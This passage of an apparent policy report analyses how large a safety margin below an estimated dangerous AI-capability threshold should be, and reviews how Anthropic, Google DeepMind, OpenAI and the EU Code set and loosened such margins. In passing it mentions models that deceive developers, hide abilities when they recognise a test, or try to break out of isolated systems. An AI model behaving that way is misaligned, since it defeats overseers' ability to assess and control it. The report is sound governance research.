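| 2 doublings | 4.3 doublings (17 months) | 3.7% | 6.3 doublings (25 months) | 0.3% |
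| 5 doublings | 6.6 doublings (27 months) | 12% | 13.0 doublings (52 months) | 0.7% |
| 9 doublings | 4.8 doublings (19 months) | 33% | 20.5 doublings (82 months) | 1.4% |

At C = 100, the best margin rises from 4.3 to 6.6 doublings as s goes from 2 to 5, then falls to 4.8 when s is 9. A margin only helps if the threshold lies in the range of capability it rules out. When s is 2, the doubling just below the estimate has a 19 percent chance of containing the threshold, so ruling it out saves an expected 19 months of progress and gives up four. When s is 9, the chance is about 4.4 percent, so ruling out the same doubling saves barely more than the four months it gives up, and ruling out doublings further down saves even less. At s = 10, ruling out even the most likely doubling saves less than four months, so the best margin is zero.

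A standard deviation of nine doublings means the regulator knows almost nothing about where the threshold lies. With an estimate of 160 hours, two-thirds of the probability falls between task lengths of 19 minutes and more than 40 years. The regulator gives up most of its protection because keeping it would mean sacrificing too much, and it faces a one-in-three chance of overshoot.

The reversal also depends on the stakes. The best margin peaks when the uncertainty, converted into months of progress, is about a quarter of C. The peak is at an s of about 6 doublings for C = 100 and about 60 for C = 1,000, which is far beyond any plausible uncertainty. Someone who puts C at 1,000 should therefore always respond to more uncertainty with a larger margin. At s = 9, the formula would set their trigger at tasks that take a person less than half a second. Models passed that level long ago, so by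 this formula that person should want to stop now.

Environmental economists have found the same pattern. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, studied a manager who decides how much pollution to let into a system such as a lake. Above an unknown level of pollution, the lake starts to release extra pollutant itself. If the manager is sure that the lake is well below this threshold, there is no reason to cut pollution as a precaution. If the manager is somewhat unsure, a cut is worthwhile because it might prevent a crossing. But if the threshold could be almost anywhere, even a large cut hardly changes the chance of crossing it. Earlier studies that solved similar models numerically had missed the pattern or dismissed it as a computing artefact.

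The lake in Brozović and Schlenker's model can recover after crossing the threshold, and they expect that an irreversible threshold would give the manager more reason to avoid crossing it. The published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), suggests that the pattern could help explain why regulators give conflicting arguments about how to respond to uncertainty. Similarly, two people who agree about the stakes of AI and the best estimate of the threshold could still want very different triggers because one trusts the estimate more.

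### When a larger overshoot does more harm

The model treats an hour's overshoot as just as bad as a year's. Suppose instead that each doubling beyond the threshold does as much harm as losing k months of progress. The regulator should then widen the margin until the chance of overshoot falls to 1/(gk). If k is 100, an extra doubling of margin delays progress by four months and prevents harm equal to 100 lost months whenever developers would otherwise have overshot by at least one doubling, so the regulator should accept a 4 percent chance of overshoot.

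This is the newsvendor rule from operations research. A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing the demand. If each missed sale loses 90 cents and each unsold copy loses 10, the seller should order enough to meet demand with 90 percent probability. The acceptable chance of running out stays at 10 percent however uncertain demand is, so a seller with less predictable customers needs a larger reserve.

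The margin behaves in the same way. With k = 100, it is about 4.3 doublings for s = 2, almost the same as before, but it keeps growing, to 9.5 doublings for s = 5 and 16.5 for s = 9. So great uncertainty justifies a smaller margin only if the threshold is a cliff. If going further past the threshold keeps making matters worse, as it would if each stronger model were harder to control, more uncertainty calls for a larger margin.

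Engineers who test products against a limit also leave a margin, called a *guard band*. If a part must not exceed 10 millimetres and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 0.01 millimetres, an inspector might accept only parts that measure 9.98 or less. A part that measures exactly 9.98 has about a 2 percent chance of being too large. The equivalent margin for AI would be gL + 2s, which is 4.75 doublings, or 19 months, when s is 2.

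A guard band is easier to defend in public than a best margin, because the regulator only has to name an acceptable chance of error and never has to put a value on a catastrophe. But the rule ignores what is lost by pausing early, and at s = 9 it requires a margin of 75 months. It also relies on knowing how large the measurement errors are, which an inspector can learn by measuring thousands of parts but nobody can learn for estimates of an AI threshold that no one has yet crossed.

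### Estimates that are badly wrong

A normal distribution makes large errors very rare, so the last rows of the first table may be too optimistic. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the forecasters have misunderstood the problem, in which case the right standard deviation is six doublings instead of two. A margin of four doublings then leaves an 8 percent chance of overshoot instead of 5, and a margin of six leaves 2.3 percent instead of 0.4. Going from six to eight doublings gives up eight more months and only halves the remaining risk, whereas under the original assumption it would have reduced the risk about thirtyfold.

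At C = 100 this possibility hardly changes the best margin, which rises from 4.3 to 4.4 doublings. At C = 1,000 it raises the margin from 6.3 to 7.6 doublings, an increase of about five months. So the more someone worries about an overshoot, the more their choice of margin depends on the part of the distribution that nobody has evidence about. A claim that some margin keeps the risk below 1 percent rests mostly on an assumption about how often experts are badly wrong.

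### Whether stopping makes the situation safe

The model assumes there is no danger once development has stopped. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, explain that this is reasonable when there is a fixed threshold but the manager doesn't know where it is. For example, a town that pumps groundwater near the coast may lower the water table so far that seawater flows in. Each further drop risks crossing that threshold, but there is no hazard in holding the water table at a level it has already reached safely. The assumption is not reasonable when chance events such as the weather can set off the disaster, because the hazard then continues even if nothing changes.

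The two kinds correspond to step hazard and state hazard. If AI risk is all step hazard, the margin only has to prevent the overshoot. Tsur and Zemel show that a manager facing this kind of risk should stop earlier than one who doesn't. For a range of starting levels, the best plan is to stay put, because going further isn't worth the danger and going back gains nothing.

With state hazard, the capability level at which development stops matters even if nobody has crossed a threshold. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is still fairly safe. At the top of the range, with the safety knowledge built up during full-speed development, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month of waiting. Half of the hazard in the scenario is assumed to be state hazard. If that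 is even roughly right, a pause triggered close to the threshold would be too dangerous to use, and the margin should be larger than the formula suggests.

State hazard can also weaken the case for caution if the regulator has no influence over it. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) compares four situations for the manager of a resource such as a fishery. The stock may collapse entirely or just grow more slowly afterwards, and the manager may or may not be able to affect the probability. If the stock will collapse at a random date regardless of what the manager does, the best plan is to fish harder before then. If collapse is more likely at low stocks, the risk could justify either more or less fishing, because the manager wants both to prevent the collapse and to profit before it comes. If heavier fishing makes a lasting fall in growth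 more likely, but existing fish would survive it, the manager should always be more careful.

For AI, the value of a safety margin depends on whether stopping one developer makes crossing the threshold less likely. If a rival will cross it anyway, a company that stops early gives up progress without making anyone much safer. A margin does help when an agreement covers all the leading developers.

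Tsur and Zemel disagree with the finding that greater uncertainty can justify less caution. According to Brozović and Schlenker, Tsur and Zemel's earlier work concluded that when only the threshold's location is uncertain, more uncertainty always makes the manager more careful. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "more uncertainty". In Tsur and Zemel's models, it raises the chance that the next step sets off the event, whereas in the model above it spreads the same total probability over a wider range, so any particular step may become less dangerous.

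### Learning from steps that went well

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator sets the margin once and learns nothing as AI advances. If the regulator would notice a crossing immediately, each step without one shows that the threshold is higher, and the probability assigned to the levels already passed shifts to the levels ahead.

This makes the next step riskier than the original bell curve implied. It also changes what the regulator stands to lose, since a crossing would cut short any further progress. With both corrections, the condition for stopping compares the cost of another doubling with C times the chance that the threshold lies in it, given that it did not lie lower. At C = 100, the best margin rises from 4.3 to 4.4 doublings for s = 2, from 6.6 to 7.1 for s = 5, and from 4.8 to 8.1 for s = 9. The margin still shrinks when s is large enough, but the decline now starts later,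 when s is about 9, and the margin falls to 5.7 doublings when s is 15.

A regulator can decide in advance how far below the estimated threshold to set the trigger. Tsur and Zemel point out that a good initial plan already accounts for the possibility that no disaster happens along the way, so the manager has no reason to revise it when none does. A government that raises its trigger because models have come close to it without incident counts the same evidence twice.

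### Crossings that show only later

Passing a dangerous level of AI capability might not cause visible harm straight away. A model could be good enough to deceive its developers for months before anyone found out. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study this problem in general, with climate change and pandemics as their main examples. They compare it to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice gives way. The planner in their model doesn't know when the threshold has been crossed.

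The planner must therefore track the "legacy of the past", the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe. It falls with each month without visible harm and rises with each step beyond what has already been tried. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the latest models crossed the threshold, and that a crossing would have a 10 percent chance of producing visible harm each month. The chance that they crossed it falls to about 18 percent after one month without harm and about 7 percent after a year. Fast recent progress leaves a larger legacy than the same progress spread over many years, because problems have had less time to appear.

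How the planner should respond to a large legacy depends on whether retreating would limit the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the level at which the planner would stop if every step immediately revealed whether it had triggered a catastrophe with the level to aim for if a catastrophe were certain to come. If the second is higher, a large legacy makes the planner fatalistic. Disaster is probably on its way and little can soften it, so the planner may as well collect the benefits while they last. If the second is lower, the planner should pull back sharply, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then go forward again, perhaps beyond the level where the retreat began.

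For AI, the second case would mean stopping further training and temporarily withdrawing the newest models when a trigger is reached. This would make sense if a loss of control did less damage with fewer powerful models running. The comparison isn't exact, because the level in their model can go down, whereas a company's researchers will still know how to build an AI model after the company switches it off.

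Danger can also keep building after the activity stops. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) adds a delay between physical conditions and the hazard they create, and finds that this delay significantly changes the best policy. Something similar would happen with AI if people kept finding better ways to use existing models during a pause. A regulator that expects this should include the extra capability in gL, even though no one is training new models.

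### Revising the trigger

A fixed trigger ignores useful information when tests and experiments can show more than that no disaster has happened yet. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn about a new technology. People can learn by doing, which means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens, but the scaling may be irreversible. They can also learn by waiting, holding the technology at one level while time passes, though this delays its benefits.

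In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator sets rules for a company that may know more than the regulator does, and that gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society as a whole. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the rule with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of the technology based on the date and what the regulator has learned so far. Below the cap, the company can choose its own pace without paying anything.

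The regulator sets the cap it would choose if it ran the company itself with its own information. A company that knows no more than the regulator will do no worse than that. If a company with more to gain from speed than society does still chooses to go slower, it has probably seen a reason for caution that applies to society too, so its extra knowledge can only help.

They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that both has that guarantee and would never give the regulator good reason to replace it later. That is useful for a trigger that a government sets years ahead, since companies will press the government to raise the limit as soon as their models reach it. But the proof only covers a regulator that changes its mind for good reasons, not one that gives in to lobbying, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap.

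The small model shows roughly how new evidence could change the best margin. Suppose a regulator with C = 100 and s = 5 stops development 6.6 doublings below the trigger's reference point, which is the estimated threshold minus the 0.75 doublings of progress made during the stop. If research during the pause reduces s to 2 without changing the estimate, the best margin falls to 4.3 doublings, and the regulator can allow about nine more months of progress. If the research also shows that the threshold is two doublings lower than estimated, the regulator loses eight of those nine months. Better evidence can also raise the best margin if the regulator starts out knowing almost nothing. Reducing s from 9 to 5, for example, raises it from 4.8 doublings to 6.6. By then development may already have passed the new trigger. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the technology as irreversible, so their cap can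 rise but never fall.

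## What margins do company policies and laws leave, and have they held?

The leading AI companies have published policies in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise precautions for models that reach them. The safety margin determines how early those precautions start. In 2023 Anthropic set its margin at a sixfold gap in effective compute, but it dropped the figure thirteen months later. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union now describe their margins only in words.

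When a model reaches the trigger, most company policies call for added safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft. Development then continues, rather than stopping soon afterward as the previous section assumed. A company gives up much less by acting early if it only has to add safeguards, so one that adds them early may still be slow to stop training.

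### What a margin has to cover

Models gain capability between tests and during them. Anthropic (2023) explained in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that thorough tests take time, partly because testers may have to train the model further to find out what it can do.

Models also improve after their original training. Users find better prompts, and developers can connect a model to a web browser, write software that guides it through long tasks, or *fine-tune* it (train it a little more on a particular kind of work). Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) reviewed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have raised the test score by the same amount. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold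 one, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

Those figures come from published results rather than new experiments, and each gain applies only to tasks that suit the method. A web browser helps a model answer questions about recent events but not solve equations, so the gains don't simply multiply. The review came out before companies began selling models that reason step by step at length, so it may understate what post-training methods can add today.

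Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear to lack dangerous knowledge that it has. In 2023 Anthropic therefore classified a model by what it could do after extra work with the best methods known at the time, costing up to 1 percent of the model's training cost. The margin still had to cover methods that nobody had invented.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders may try harder than the company's own testers to bring out a model's abilities. Google makes an exception for AI research abilities, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into bringing them out than it does, and because it can check how much its models are speeding up its own work. A model that recognises a test and hides what it can do would be harder to catch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the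 limits of its own assessment, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50 percent on a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

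Anthropic planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level that worried it. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that passes at 99 units would next be tested at about 400, still a third below the dangerous level.

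If the tests gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and study the model. It could resume once it had finished the safeguards, or if the tests proved too cautious and it had written better ones. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

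In October 2024 Anthropic removed the sixfold figure because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent rounds had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A year earlier it had expected to tighten its margins as models became more dangerous, perhaps by testing at every doubling of effective compute and leaving a larger buffer.

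Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, no longer ties assessments to compute. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It separately analyses any public release significantly more capable than the models it has already assessed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

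Anthropic has moved its thresholds as well. In 2024 it changed the self-copying tasks from a trigger for ASL-3 into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that a model with those abilities did not need ASL-3 safeguards. That may have been a sensible correction, but raising a threshold lets models become more capable before the policy requires stronger safeguards, just as a smaller margin would. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company raised a threshold because it learned something or because the old one was inconvenient.

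### How many months a compute multiple lasts

If effective compute grows G-fold in a year, a margin of M-fold lasts

12 × ln M / ln G months.

In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic uses these numbers to illustrate a definition, not as measurements. Gan cites measurements in which training compute doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year. If algorithms improved at the rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute would then grow 12-fold (4 × 3) in a year.

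If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts 12 × ln 6 / ln 9, or about 9.8 months. The footnote also describes a case where developers make two years' ordinary progress in one. Effective compute then grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, and the buffer lasts half as long.

| Multiple of effective compute | Months at 9-fold growth a year | Months at 12-fold | Months at 81-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
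| 1.5 (gap left in the worst case under the 2023 schedule) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 (Anthropic's interval between tests) | 7.6 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 (most post-training methods exceeded this) | 8.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 (Anthropic's 2023 buffer) | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 (some post-training methods exceeded this) | 16.4 | 14.5 | 8.2 |

If a model narrowly avoided triggering the alarm at one test, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, reducing the sixfold buffer to 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5-fold. Anthropic would then have had about two months to interpret the results and stop, rather than nearly ten.

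A new post-training method could use up the buffer even faster. A method worth a fivefold increase in compute would use most of it at once, and one worth a twentyfold increase would be more than three times the buffer. This matters only if the method helps with the dangerous task and the testers hadn't already tried it. The yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency may already include some of these methods, so adding them separately could count them twice.

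The conversion assumes smooth progress. If the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, 9.8 months is about 2.3 doublings. That is just over half the best margin in the previous section's model for a threshold uncertain by two doublings and an overshoot as bad as losing 100 months of progress.

If METR is right that help from AI has made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, the last column may already be the better guide. With six months between checks, a sixfold buffer is enough for the threefold growth expected at the ordinary rate, but not for the ninefold growth expected at the doubled rate. A company that needs the margin mainly for time to build safeguards should therefore set it in months and calculate the compute multiple from the fastest growth it considers plausible.

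### What Google, OpenAI and the EU Code require

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the lowest levels at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version added an "alert threshold" to the early-warning tests.

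Version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps the alert threshold. Google sets it to warn if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. Google doesn't specify how large the buffer should be, but it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the buffer. If assessments are six months apart and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the alert would have to come at no more than a third of the critical level's effective compute, before allowing for errors in the tests.

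When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may reset the threshold. A model that reaches the critical level for AI research needs safeguards before external release and before high-risk use inside the company. Google can continue developing the model without these safeguards as long as it judges the weights secure enough, and it may base this judgment partly on how well other companies protect similar models.

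Google also added Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1. These cover significant risks that appear below the critical levels and call for proportionate safeguards, so the company can respond earlier and more mildly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, welcomed the addition but criticised Google for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

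OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical. Reaching High can therefore serve as a warning that Critical may follow, but OpenAI does not set a distance between the two in compute or months.

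OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute costs. Safeguards can slow research a little even if nobody intends them to. If all of OpenAI's research bore that cost, and research speed rose with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the research would be about a tenth slower.

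The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) explicitly requires a safety margin. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory defines in advance how much risk it will accept, then leaves a margin when it judges whether a model meets that standard. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

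Under the Code, signatories may continue developing a model or offering it to customers only if they find its risks acceptable, so a margin can stop development as well as trigger safeguards. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company with a loose definition of acceptable risk could leave a wide margin and still take more risk than a stricter company with a narrow margin.

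Companies have also written separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic's equivalent document is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. If he is right, a regulator who enforced only that document would miss these internal models, which matter most for automated AI research because a company can use them for months before release.

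### Safeguards adopted before anyone was sure

Companies have several times applied safeguards before confirming that a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without firm evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

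In these cases the companies applied safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was safe enough without them. Under such a rule, safeguards start earlier when tests become less informative, because danger is harder to rule out. A fixed buffer wouldn't adjust this way. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it also applies safeguards before models reach its critical levels, as a standard part of development.

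These decisions are good evidence that companies will accept false alarms when the only consequence is extra safeguards. The companies released all three models. If the rule had required them to stop training whenever they could not rule out danger, they would have lost much more because of the same doubts, and the testers would have come under far more pressure to rule danger out.

These decisions also did not test Anthropic's sixfold buffer, because the company had removed it about seven months before it first used ASL-3 safeguards. So nobody knows whether the buffer would have given enough warning, or whether Anthropic would have paused if the warning had come.

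### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity just under seven months after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, its first High one. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would rise about 3.5-fold in that time. Anthropic's old rule of testing at each fourfold increase would therefore have allowed a model to go from OpenAI's High level to its Critical level without a test, apart from the three-monthly checks.

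According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had seven months to prepare safeguards for developing such a model. A critique of the 2025 Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the company hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and OpenAI was still rewriting its rules when Astra approached that level.

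OpenAI's specific warning came only 25 days before it confirmed that Astra had Critical capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out such capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert judgment and tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Both the pause and the confirmation came before the public release, so the policy did give OpenAI time to restrict what customers could do.

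The company raised the possibility of Critical capabilities more than three weeks after the first serious incident, the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in happened during a test, so safeguards that apply only at release could not have prevented it. A margin that protects against misuse by customers can still be too small to protect against danger inside the laboratory, because the company trains and tests a model before anyone else can use it.

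OpenAI has since tied its safeguards more closely to development. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. It also monitors every internal use that involves tools. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. A model that repeatedly fails a review could in effect trigger a slowdown, although OpenAI does not say in advance how long it would wait.

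### A threshold reached on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest to the one this report mainly discusses. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automated research is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

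Anthropic gave itself a margin by including expected progress, but the margin depends on its own forecasts. The company warned potential investors on 2 November 2026 that it might soon meet the threshold (Playtech, *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*). Eight days later it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the declaration, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

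Anthropic therefore acted before it believed that any released model had reached the dangerous level. The filing, as Zinner quotes it, doesn't give a date for the future models, so nobody can say how long before. The public had about a week's notice. Anthropic had also changed the threshold in July to exclude cases in which AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements, might be sensible, but it has not set any.

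When a model meets the threshold, the policy mainly calls for safeguards. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development that AI will check for problems, and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits important information.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic then delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic then delays until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

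Neither situation looks common. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. With a gap that small, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close. It can still choose to delay in other circumstances, as it did when it put off pretraining its next model. The policy leaves such decisions to the company's judgment, so an outsider could not have predicted that delay from the threshold.

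### Why companies loosened their commitments

Every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) up to 2.2 included a pledge to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

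Competition also shaped OpenAI's changes. Under its first framework, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. If two companies both followed this rule for critical-risk models, each might wait for the other to release one first. But once a less cautious developer did so, the rule would no longer stop either company from releasing its own.

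OpenAI now argues for shared standards. In the December proposal that InfoCom describes, OpenAI's leaders point out that the company had paused training even though this weakened its competitive position and it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They think common rules would let companies keep building more capable models without penalising those that take more precautions.

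These arguments explain why a company might refuse to accept unlimited losses from stopping alone. They explain less well why it couldn't keep a margin for safeguards that it can maintain whatever its competitors do. Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, saying that nobody could calculate the right size. But uncertainty about the right size doesn't make zero the best estimate. The company could have kept a provisional figure and revised it as its tests improved.

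Critics care most about the broken commitment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to amend it with its board's approval, so the pledge held only as long as the board was willing to keep it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly called OpenAI's framework not much of a commitment, because it is vague about how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

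Calvin also objected that Anthropic had given up its promise to slow or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict filters on biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi accepted that these were substantial but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money or time for safety, but it doesn't address Calvin's complaint that the company no longer promises to slow or stop.

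## When is it better to spread a delay than to pause once?

A company or government willing to slow AI down can usually delay for only a limited number of months before rivals catch up. It can use those months all in one pause, or a few at a time as capability advances. If every month in the critical window is worth the same, spreading the delay never beats putting all of it at the capability level where the threshold is most likely to be, even though spreading sounds safer when nobody knows where the threshold is.

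### Twelve months and four bands

Suppose a developer can delay for a total of twelve months, and the critical window lies in one of four successive bands of capability. In this invented example, the probability is 40 percent for the first band, 30 for the second, 20 for the third and 10 for the fourth. Delay helps only if it is spent in the band that contains the window.

A single twelve-month pause in the first band gives an average of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 useful months, while pausing for three months in each band always gives three. Every other split also does worse than the single pause, because each month moved out of the first band goes to one that is less likely to be right.

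The single pause, though, has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing. Accepting a lower average to avoid that risk makes sense if the first few months in the right band achieve much more than the later ones. felipecalerof thinks they might, because researchers could exhaust what they can learn at one level of capability and need stronger models to make further progress.

Suppose the value of the delay is the square root of the months spent in the right band, so four months are worth only twice as much as one. The single pause now scores 0.4 × √12, or 1.39, and the even spread scores √3, or 1.73. The best plan scores 1.90. It divides the time in proportion to the squares of the chances, so that one more month would add the same expected value in every band. The developer therefore slows most where the threshold is most likely to be, spending 6.4 months in the first band, 3.6 in the second,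 1.6 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth.

The square root may exaggerate the case for spreading. Returns diminish more slowly in Gan's model, where a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard (a figure Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments). Twelve months therefore achieve as much as 7.5 months would if returns did not diminish. The square root also leaves out the time that AI would spend in each band without any delay, when researchers would already do the most valuable work. The table compares these assumptions. Scores are comparable only within a row.

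| Value of time in the right band | One pause in the first band | Three months in each band | Best split | Months added to each band in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month worth the same | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 12, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gan's diminishing returns | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 7.7, 4.3, 0, 0 |
| Square root of added months | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 6.4, 3.6, 1.6, 0.4 |
| Square root of all months, if each band normally takes one month | 2.04 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 7.3, 3.7, 1.1, 0 |
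| Square root of all months, if each band normally takes six months | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.18 | 9.4, 2.6, 0, 0 |

An even spread beats the single pause in only one row of the table. A split weighted towards the likelier bands does best whenever returns diminish, but it barely improves on the single pause if AI would spend six months in each band anyway. Spreading helps most when AI would otherwise move quickly through the bands. It could help a good deal in Gan's scenario, where AI at full speed covers the upper half of the capability range in about three months.

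All these scores assume that safety work in the wrong band is worthless. If work done on weaker models still helps with stronger ones, an early pause looks much better. When the score is the square root of added months and a month in an earlier band counts for at least 0.29 of a month in the critical one, the best plan is to spend all twelve months in the first band. In Gan's model, early knowledge keeps its full value, and the earliest pause is best unless safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early knowledge fades. Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on the first of those conditions. The argument for spreading a delay therefore assumes that returns diminish quickly and that most safety work has to wait for models close to the dangerous ones.

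### Evidence, slow reactions and adjustable limits

Another reason to spread the delay is that the developer may learn more about the threshold along the way. Suppose again that every month is worth the same, and that tests detect the critical band half the time while AI is in it, with no false alarms. The developer could keep all twelve months in reserve until a test gave a warning, and use them in the fourth band if no warning had come. This plan gives 12 × (0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 6.6 useful months on average, compared with 4.8 for pausing immediately in the first band. It does better as long as the tests detect the critical band more than a third of the time.

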